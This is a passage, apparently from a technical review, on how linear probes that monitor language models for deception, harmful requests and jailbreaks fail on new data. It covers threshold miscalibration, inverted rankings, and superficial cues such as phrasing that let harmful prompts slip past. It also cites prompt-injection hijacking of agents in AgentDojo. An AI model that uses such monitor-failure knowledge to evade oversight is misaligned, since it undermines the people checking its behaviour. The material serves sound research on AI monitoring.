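Another approach lowers the probability of a positive as distance from the known examples increases. For instance, a developer could multiply the probe's probability by exp(−D²/9), where D is the distance from the average positive. The average positive keeps its probability of 0.88. For (4, 9), D² is 90, so the probability falls from 0.9997 to about 0.00005. The region where the probability exceeds any fixed threshold is now bounded in every direction.

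Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied this idea to AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Such networks normally end with a softmax, a function that turns the raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, which leaves no probability for an unknown class. Their replacement, OpenMax, works as follows:

1. For each class, average the vectors of raw scores over the training images that the network classifies correctly.
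2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. This distribution, a standard model for extreme values, gives the probability that an image at a given distance is an outlier.
3. For a new image, reduce the scores of the ten highest-ranked classes according to how far the image lies from each class average.
4. Give the amount removed to an additional "unknown" class, and compute the probabilities over all 1,001 classes.
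5. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if no class is probable enough.

For example, if the top class has a raw score of 10 and the distance reduces it by 70%, the class keeps 3 and the other 7 are added to the score for "unknown".

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of raw scores. They tested it on 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get a confident label from the network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best rejection threshold. It also outperformed a 1-vs-set machine applied to the same raw scores, with an F-measure of 0.595 against 0.407.

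OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as a new species of shark when another shark is among the known classes. Safety probes face many such cases. The harmless question "How to kill a Python process" shares wording with harmful requests, so its activations may well lie close to theirs. If they do, a rule based on distance would not reject the question, and the probe would still wrongly flag it as harmful.

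OpenMax can't be applied directly to a binary probe. It uses 1,000 class scores, and an image of a real shark raises the scores for other sharks and large fish as well as its own. A probe produces only one score, which is the same for the activations (4, 9) and (4, 0). Measuring an input's distance from familiar data would therefore require the full activations and a separate detector fitted to that data.

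### Better classifiers often notice more unknowns

Special open-set methods may be less necessary than these examples suggest. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers' accuracy on known classes with how well their confidence separates known from unknown classes, measured by AUROC. The correlation between the two was 0.95 across three methods on small benchmarks, such as training on six of the ten digits and detecting the other four.

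They then tested a wider range of networks on 1,000 known ImageNet classes and two sets of 1,000 unknown ones. The correlation was 0.63 for unknown classes very different from the known ones and 0.88 for similar ones. It was at least 0.99 on both sets within the ResNet family alone.

Improving the classifier also improved detection of unknown classes. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the small benchmarks, longer training, more varied image distortions and similar measures raised the AUROC of the simplest method, which uses only the highest softmax probability, from 0.577 to 0.827. Using the highest raw score instead gave 0.830, slightly above the best specialised method. Raw scores keep information about the size of the network's internal features, which tends to be smaller for unknown classes. In practice, many unknown images are therefore unlike (4, 9), whose score is far larger than any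 in training.

Detection was still far from perfect. One ResNet had an AUROC of 0.787 on the dissimilar ImageNet classes and 0.728 on the similar ones. Similarity mattered much more than the number of unknown classes, since increasing that number from 1,000 to 10,000 random classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.006. A vision transformer also did not fit the trend, although its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

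Vaze and colleagues offer calibration as an explanation for the correlation. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and better classifiers may be better calibrated. However, calibration on familiar classes doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar ones, so the explanation gives a reason to expect the correlation but doesn't prove it.

The result may not carry over to probes, for several reasons. The image classifiers improved by training the whole network, which can give it better features, while training a probe only fits a direction to a frozen model. A classifier with many classes can give an unknown image a low score for all of them, but a binary probe's closest equivalent to "none of the above" is a score near the boundary. Probes are also often almost perfect on their own test data, so their scores vary little and give little basis for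 predicting transfer.

Follow-up work also suggests caution about benchmark results. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that Outlier Exposure, which trains on additional examples of outliers, was the best method on standard benchmarks but struggled in larger tests. Methods sensitive to feature size did well more consistently.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

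Open-set recognition asks whether an input belongs to a known class. A developer who moves a deception probe from recited facts to sales negotiations has a different question, which is how many errors it will make there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on that number. Leaving out a term for limited sample size, it is

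ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S is the source domain, which supplies the training data, and T is the target domain. For a classifier h:

- ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source, which a held-out test set can estimate.
- d(S, T) measures how differently the two domains look to classifiers of this type. Take any two linear probes and find how often they disagree on the source and on the target. The largest possible gap between these two rates, times two, is d(S, T).
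- λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

If the source error is 1%, d(S, T) is 0.3 and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 18%. A nearly perfect held-out result is therefore weak evidence of transfer, since it shows only that the source error is small.

The bound gives no such guarantee if a linear classifier can perfectly tell the two domains apart. In that case d(S, T) is 2, so the bound on the error rate is at least 100%. Perfect separation is likely for datasets with different formats, given how many numbers an activation contains. Even without perfect separation, the omitted term is a problem:

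4 √[ (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and V measures how flexible the type of classifier is. For linear probes on 8,192 numbers, V is 8,193. With a million examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.95, which exceeds the maximum possible error rate of 1.

A probe can do well on new data even when the bound is useless, because the bound covers the worst classifier with a given source error. Suppose the two clusters in the earlier example move from (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to (−1, 9) and (1, 9), perhaps because every text is now in another language. The probe still classifies everything correctly, because it ignores the second entry. But a line at 4.5 on that entry separates the old domain from the new one perfectly, so d(S, T) is 2 and the bound is useless.

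The term λ separates two causes of failure. If λ is large, no linear probe works on both domains, and more careful training on the source can't fix this. This could happen if both datasets contain role-play but one counts a character's false statement as a lie and the other doesn't. If λ is small, some linear probe works on both domains, but training on the source may not have found it.

The general truth probe that Ying and colleagues trained suggests that λ is small for the kinds of falsehood they studied. Finding λ requires labelled target examples, but estimating the difference between the domains requires only unlabelled ones. Ben-David and colleagues suggest approximating this difference by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, which a developer could do with ordinary traffic. Low classifier accuracy would suggest that the domains are similar, making the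 probe more likely to generalize if λ is also small.

### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected at all

Because a probe may fail on unfamiliar inputs, a second detector could flag those inputs so that the probe abstains. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether such a detector can be learned from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every allowed combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

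With no restrictions on these combinations, the task isn't learnable with any non-trivial type of classifier. The difficulty arises when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so that both sometimes produce the same activation. If unfamiliar inputs make up 1% of traffic, the detector should usually accept that activation, and if they make up 99%, it should usually reject it. Training examples of familiar inputs alone don't show which case applies.

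Fang and colleagues showed that even when overlap is ruled out, the neural networks they considered can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended this negative result to any classifier, even when the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case. After any finite number of examples, an unfamiliar class could still lie in the gaps between them.

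If every unfamiliar input is guaranteed to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest, without accepting any unfamiliar inputs. As training examples accumulate, the accepted region comes to cover nearly all familiar inputs.

| Relation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
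| Any relation, including overlap | No (Fang and colleagues) |
| No overlap, but no minimum distance | No, in general (Garov and Chaudhuri) |
| A gap larger than a fixed τ | Yes, but no single sample size is enough for every case |
| The same gap, and a familiar region of limited size | Yes, with one sample size for all cases |

Even the case in the last row can require more data than anyone could collect. If familiar activations are spread evenly over a 100-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, covering it takes more than 5¹⁰⁰ balls of radius τ. Real activations are less spread out, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of real data may explain why practical detectors work better than the general theory implies.

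*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves similar impossibility results when performance is measured by AUROC. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, the difficulty isn't only a matter of choosing the right one.

These theorems rule out a universal detector that learns from familiar inputs alone and reliably warns whenever an input is unlike the probe's training data. A detector for a particular kind of novelty remains possible, especially if that novelty is far from the familiar data. A new type of lie is hard to detect if its activations are close to those of honest answers. The theorems don't show that a deception probe must fail on new lies, because the probe is trained on both honest and deceptive examples and has to recognise deception rather than unfamiliarity.

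### The case for an unbounded half-space

The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to trust positive labels far from the training data, which all the remedies above treat as suspect. It holds that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Suppose an activation is the sum of a vector for deception, scaled by how strongly deception is present, and other vectors for topic, language and everything else. If w has a positive dot product with the deception vector and is orthogonal to the others, the score depends only on deception, and an unbounded half-space is the right shape for the positive region. In that case, the input (4, 9) is strongly deceptive and has an unfamiliar topic, so a probability of 0.9997 is appropriate. Reducing it because the input is far from the training data would cause a miss.

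Studies of the properties that safety probes target provide evidence for this view. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists studies that found linear representations of truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy, deception and harmful behaviour in particular models. It also lists exceptions for other concepts. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. Not every concept is a direction, so evidence about one concept doesn't settle whether another is.

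A probe's accuracy can depend on how its labels define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the labels were "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy reached 99%. A developer's category of "deception" could likewise differ from the one that the model represents linearly.

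They conclude that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset. This is a problem for the half-space argument, which requires the claim to hold on inputs outside any dataset the developer has tested. The mathematical theory doesn't solve this problem, because its main results cover only the final layer, while probes usually read earlier ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims.

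One standard version is also weaker than the argument requires. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition in which adding a concept's vector to an activation raises the probability of that concept. This definition only covers moving a given input along the vector's direction. Two different inputs at the same position along that direction could still have different probabilities, in which case no single boundary works for both.

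A concept may be hard to read with a linear method even if it has its own direction. Models may represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) calls the superposition hypothesis. The features then interfere slightly with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between a model storing features linearly and a linear method being able to read them, and finds a gap between what linear and non-linear methods can achieve.

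A small error in w can have a similar effect. Suppose the correct direction is (2, 0) but the probe learns (2, 0.5). If the second entry of every training input is near zero, the two directions give nearly the same scores on the training data. On a harmless input at (−1, 9), the correct score is −2, but the learned direction gives 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. Such an error can matter more the further an input lies from the training data.

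For the half-space argument to justify trusting a probe on unfamiliar inputs, several conditions must hold:

- The property that the developer labels must have a direction at the probe's layer, and the direction must stay the same on the new inputs.
- The probe must find that direction closely enough that other features hardly affect the score, including features that never varied in training.
- The same position along the direction must mean the same thing in every context, including contexts where the property hardly applies, such as a request for a poem. Otherwise one threshold can't separate positives from negatives.

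Ying and colleagues' general truth directions give some support to the first condition. The second is harder to meet with narrow training data, since Yoo and Skapars' most reliable way of finding a better direction needed labels from the new kind of deception.

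## The alarm threshold and why it fails separately from the ranking

A probe can rank new inputs almost perfectly and still miss most positives, or raise an alarm on a third of harmless inputs. If a new setting shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but some inputs cross the threshold the developer chose on earlier data.

### The same ranking with three different alarms

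Suppose the scores of negatives and positives are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for negatives and 3 for positives. The AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and catches 75% of positives. A new topic or format could shift every activation slightly along w, which would add the same constant to every score.

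| Change in every score | AUROC | Positives caught | Negatives flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75% | 1% | 87% |
| Down by 2 | 0.98 | 9% | Under 0.001% | 55% |
| Up by 2 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 37% | 81% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.33 after the downward shift, or raising it to 4.33 after the upward one, would restore the original alarm exactly. The AUROC does not show that either change is needed.

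The spread of the negative scores matters too, because a strict threshold lies in their tail. If their mean stays at 0 but their standard deviation rises to 1.5, the false positive rate goes from 1% to 6%, while the AUROC falls only to 0.95.

### Shifts after a model update or a change of traffic

Real model updates can shift a probe's false positive rate in either direction. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model with a later version and kept the probe and threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

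The largest rise in false positives came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-trained version. The false positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Switching between two instruction-trained versions of the same model had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

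Most of these changes resemble the normal example. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores accounted for the change in false positives to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, and the new mean alone did so in 73%. Shire and Kim turned this into a check that needs only stored benign prompts. On another 156 combinations, the check flagged 92% of those whose false positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the combinations whose rate had doubled or halved.

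The threshold can also fail when the users change but the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, a linear probe flagged 12 to 20% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users, depending on the model. Dolly had also supplied some of the probe's negative training examples, and its prompts scored lower than those of real users. In-distribution negatives can therefore make the threshold too low as well as narrow the training contrast.

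An alarm threshold can work roughly as intended in most new domains and still produce far more false positives than intended in a few. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes for rule violations in 20 regulatory domains and tested each one on the other 19. The average AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 to 0.943. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate gave a median rate of 7% in the other domains, but the rate was above 26% in about one in twenty domain pairs.

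### An error in a leading probe's threshold

A mistake in computing the threshold can have as large an effect as a shift in the data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses in a role-play dataset at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute re-implemented the probe, they could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in how the released code computed the threshold.

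The probe's score for a response is the mean of its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these means across harmless responses. The code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the calibration responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the share caught to 73.2%. The ranking stayed the same because the correction didn't change any response's score.

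Cooney and colleagues do not explain the direction of the change, which is surprising because single tokens vary more than averages. That alone would make the pooled threshold too high and the reported catch rate too low. Differences in response length could explain the change. If 98 harmless responses of 200 tokens never score above 1, and two responses of five tokens score 3 throughout, the high scores make up 2% of responses but only 0.05% of tokens. The pooled threshold would then be at most 1, and both short responses would set off the alarm.

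Cooney and colleagues set even the corrected threshold on completions of Alpaca's everyday instructions, so the 1% applies to those completions and not to honest answers given during role-play.

### High AUROC and low balanced accuracy in one contest

EleutherAI, a research group that took part in Cadenza Labs' lie-detection contest, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), published both measures for the organisers' baseline detectors, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows four results for probes on Iris, one of the two validation datasets. The mean probe averages over tokens, and the other two probes read the model's activations after an added question.

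| Probe and model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy achieved | Balanced accuracy possible with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe, Qwen | 0.950 | 0.635 | At least 0.842 |
| Follow-up probe, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.818 | At least 0.926 |
| "Did you lie?" probe, Qwen | 0.854 | 0.500 | At least 0.730 |
| "Did you lie?" probe, Gemma | 0.338 | 0.500 | No guarantee above 0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the AUROC alone. If B is the best balanced accuracy that any threshold achieves on a dataset, the AUROC on that dataset cannot exceed 1 − 2(1 − B)². An AUROC of 0.950 therefore means that B is at least 0.842. The mean probe lost at least 20 percentage points of balanced accuracy on Qwen because its threshold was in the wrong place. The "did you lie?" probe ranked Qwen's responses fairly well, but its alarm was no better than chance, probably because nearly all the scores fell on the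 same side of the threshold.

The organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. AUROC does not penalise a badly placed threshold, even though such a threshold causes errors in a deployed alarm.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a well-placed threshold can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the alarm catches 75% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, as in the normal example. In a million requests, it catches 75 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, although the AUROC is 0.98. After the upward shift of 2, there would be about 370,000 false alarms.

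For half the alarms to be correct, the threshold would have to rise to about 4.25. The alarm would then catch only 11 of the 100 harmful requests, with about 11 false alarms. This is a reason to let a probe select cases for a check that takes more resources, rather than let it block requests by itself.

Repeated checks add further false alarms. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor may have many chances to raise an alarm during one agent task. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten checks at p = 5%. Real checks on the same task are probably correlated, which would usually make the chance lower.

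When positives are rare, developers need strict thresholds, where only the highest-scoring negatives cause false alarms. AUROC gives these negatives no special weight. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested compares a prompt's activations with those of benign and malicious reference prompts. On Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for a jailbreak that appends an optimized suffix. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The other 89% scored just below the first threshold, so a small change in the calibration data could affect whether the detector catches them.

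Gao found a more extreme gap in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text injected into a tool's output can hijack an agent. A probe that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would obey the injected text in an individual attempt. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed in at least one attempt.

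Choosing probes by AUROC can therefore select the worse alarm. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% threshold made detection worse, so the method is not a reliable fix.

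### What recalibration needs

A developer can restore the false positive rate using only harmless examples from the new setting. After a model update, the developer can reuse old examples by running them through the new model. Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

The alarm threshold has to be recalibrated on new examples when the users or topics change. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated their linear probe on ToxicChat, the false positive rate returned to about 5% or less, but the average share of attacks caught across 12 types of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model. The earlier catch rates had depended on a false positive rate far above the intended 5%.

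The number of examples limits how strict a threshold the developer can justify. Suppose the developer places it at the highest of m harmless scores. The true false positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores fall below the level that a share α of harmless inputs exceeds, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability below δ, Gao's condition is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, m must be at least 59. A limit of 1% requires 299 examples, and a limit of one in 100,000, roughly what the threshold of 4.25 above would need, requires about 300,000. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the deployed system's harmless inputs. On AgentDojo, Gao had enough calibration cases for a 10% limit, but one probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. A rate this high would occur less than 0.2%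 of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

Unlabelled traffic is easier to collect, but to use it, the developer has to assume how much of it is harmful. One method adjusts the threshold so that the alarm flags the same share of traffic as before. In the normal example, with 1% of traffic harmful, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1.74% of all requests. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the developer still flags 1.74%, the threshold rises to 3.4 and the alarm catches 34% of harmful requests instead of 75%.

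Shire and Kim found the same effect when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% during a model update. On one dataset, their probes caught 37 to 42% of harmful prompts before the update and about 20 to 23% after this kind of recalibration.

Without labelled positives, a developer cannot tell how many the alarm misses. Suppose the positives' scores fall by 2, perhaps because the model has begun to lie in a new way, while the negatives' scores stay the same. A check on harmless data would still show a false positive rate of 1%, but the alarm would now catch 9% of positives, and the AUROC would have dropped to 0.76.

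### When no threshold is good enough

Once the ranking has deteriorated, even the best threshold can perform poorly. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested five harmful-prompt probes, each with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad contrast. On a set of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, their AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. With its original threshold, each probe let through only 1 to 22 of the 70 harmless prompts. Choosing new thresholds with labels from the matched prompts still left error rates of 23 to 33%.

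An inverted ranking is worse. Suppose that on a new dataset the negatives still average 0 but the positives average −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.24. The old threshold of 2.33 catches 0.04% of positives, and a threshold low enough to catch 75% of them would also flag 95% of negatives. Every threshold flags a larger share of negatives than of positives, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

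Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC on this dataset to 0.76. But the developer would need labelled examples to discover the inversion, and the reversed probe would fail on the original data, where high scores still indicate positives. EleutherAI found that all five linear probes it examined after the contest inverted on at least one deception dataset, so a single sign would not have worked on every dataset.

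## Probes for harmful and high-stakes requests on new data

Results for probes that screen user requests range from near-total failure to near-perfect transfer, and two of the most different results come from the same test prompts. The studies differ in their training data, in which tokens the probe uses and in how they measure success, and each difference explains part of the disagreement.

### A collapse from 98% accuracy

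Wang and colleagues tested seven instruction-trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a support vector machine to the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. To test on familiar data, they combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts and held out 20% of the examples. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

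For the transfer tests, the researchers trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from Dolly and to harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard benchmarks of whether models refuse such requests. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
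|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

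The Qwen2.5 14B probe trained on BeaverTails had the best results, while a probe on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the HarmBench requests.

Changing the layer made little difference. After training on BeaverTails, probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench requests. Probes on the base versions of these models did about as well as those on the instruction-trained versions. The first-layer probes were 94 to 98% accurate on familiar data. A model has done very little processing by the first layer, so simple features of the text were probably enough to tell the two training sets apart.

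### Three tests for superficial cues

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned to detect phrasing and vocabulary instead of harm. They first trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same data, using only counts of words and short word sequences. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. These counts are therefore enough to classify the familiar data, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on the same cues.

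In the second test, GPT-4o turned harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the typical phrasing, and the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. The last test used harmless questions containing alarming words from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of these questions, as mentioned earlier.

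The second test is good evidence that phrasing affects the score, but it lacks two controls. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to prefer replacements that look or sound like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", but they don't report whether the monitored models treated the resulting prompts as harmless. They also paraphrased only harmless prompts. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would have shown whether the probes still detect harm without the usual phrasing.

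### Questions in training, commands in testing

The transfer tests changed both the source and the grammatical form of the harmful prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench requests are typically commands that begin with verbs such as "write", "create" or "give", and so are most of Alpaca's harmless instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 scenarios, according to PyRIT, an open-source toolkit for testing AI systems by attacking them. The dataset in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is also built from questions and answers.

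A probe trained on harmful questions and harmless commands can separate them by form alone and miss harmful commands, as in the earlier two-feature example. The errors on Dolly fit this explanation, because Dolly contains many ordinary questions. In 14 of the 28 combinations of model, training set and harmful test set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of the harmful requests. However, Wang and colleagues don't break down the errors by form. Rewriting the HarmBench commands as questions and applying the same probes would test the explanation directly.

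Question form can't be the only cue the probes use. In the rewriting test, probes trained to separate AdvBench commands from Alpaca commands still flagged 74 to 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench. They may have used fixed phrases such as "Write a tutorial on how to", which are more common in AdvBench than in Alpaca. The broader conclusion that these probes depend on the style of their training data therefore still holds, even if the collapse on new datasets has a simpler cause than the paper suggests.

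The results also don't show how well the probes ranked the requests. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so "accuracy" on them is the true positive rate at one threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B trained on ForbiddenQuestions, that threshold gives a true positive rate of 0.4% on AdvBench and a false positive rate of 5.4% on Dolly. If the ROC curve passes through this point, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.946. At the upper value, a few harmless prompts would score very high and the rest would score below almost every harmful request, so a lower threshold would correct most of the errors.

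### The models could recognise the harm

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests as unsafe. This does not show whether a linear probe can find that information at the last token when the models are not asked about safety.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) provides evidence that it is. Doda's probes also use the activation at the last prompt token, but their training data come from SafeSwitch, an earlier system that uses a probe to decide when a model should refuse. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, Doda's probes caught 99.2 to 99.8% of AdvBench requests and 96.2 to 100% of HarmBench requests. The best of Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama 3.1 8B caught 41.7% and 29.0%, respectively.

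The two studies also use different probes, and Doda's first compresses the activation to 64 numbers. The SafeSwitch prompts may also resemble the two benchmarks more closely. Still, the comparison shows that a last-token probe can detect these requests. Wang and colleagues describe superficial learning as inherent to probing, but their experiments show only that it follows from this kind of training contrast. Doda's probes did wrongly flag 23 to 36% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

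### Varied conversations about high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues tried to remove superficial cues from the training data before fitting a probe. Their target was high-stakes interactions, such as requests for investment or medical advice. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, it relied on particular words to signal high or low stakes. They therefore built the dataset in three steps:

1. GPT-4o invented pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations.
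2. For each situation, it wrote realistic user messages that varied in tone, length, language and style.
3. It rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10 and its own confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8, along with messages that a word-count classifier could sort by a few telltale words such as "trivial".

One low-stakes example is an exasperated message about where to have dinner, which says everyone is starving and waiting "in agony". A probe that responds only to dramatic language would misclassify it. Both classes in this dataset also come from the same generator and cover the same range of styles, whereas Wang and colleagues took each class from a different source.

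The researchers trained six types of linear probe on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B that differed only in how they pooled the tokens. They tested the probes on six outside datasets: general chatbot conversations, tool use, medical records, medical dialogues, mental health posts, and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half of each test set was high-stakes. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. The top three pooling rules (attention, the plain mean, and a mean weighted towards high-scoring tokens) performed similarly.

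The probes outperformed several language models used as monitors, namely the one-billion-parameter models, a fine-tuned Gemma 12B, and prompted versions of Gemma 12B and Llama 8B. They did worse than a fine-tuned Llama 8B and prompted versions of Gemma 27B and Llama 70B. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model about 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should block users without a second check.

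Labelled examples from the new setting helped considerably. Adding just 32 improved the probes, and adding more made them outperform the prompted Llama 70B. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. This suggests that the probes learned much of the concept from the synthetic data and could learn what was missing from real examples.

The team also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find the probe's weaknesses:

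- The word "emergency" made it flag a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit. Without that word, it classified the message as low-stakes.
- It missed prompts that put unethical plans in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".
- Humour could lower the score of a dangerous request, and so could a harmless context, such as a travel itinerary followed by a request for help harassing people.

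The word filter had therefore reduced the reliance on vocabulary but not eliminated it. The researchers say the phrase "minor wound" can also lower the score when the situation is serious.

Their test sets may also be easier than real traffic. The researchers discarded test conversations with middling stakes, as they had for training, so the borderline cases are missing. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could do well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels, but probes did worse on datasets where the annotators agreed less with each other.

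### Class averages and fitted boundaries on unseen benchmarks

Training on several existing datasets is another way to vary the contrast. *When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 paper on detecting malicious prompts, does this and tests the probes on whole datasets held out of training. It reports an AUROC of 0.912 for probes on raw activations and 0.838 for probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features.

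In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested whether the fitting method affects this kind of transfer. They used nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. In each transfer test, they trained probes on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. All their main probes use the last token of the prompt. The simplest is a logistic regression on the most accurate layer. The others score every layer, using either the difference of means or logistic regression, and then combine these scores with another logistic regression.

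| Probe | AUROC when all seven benchmarks are in training | AUROC on the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
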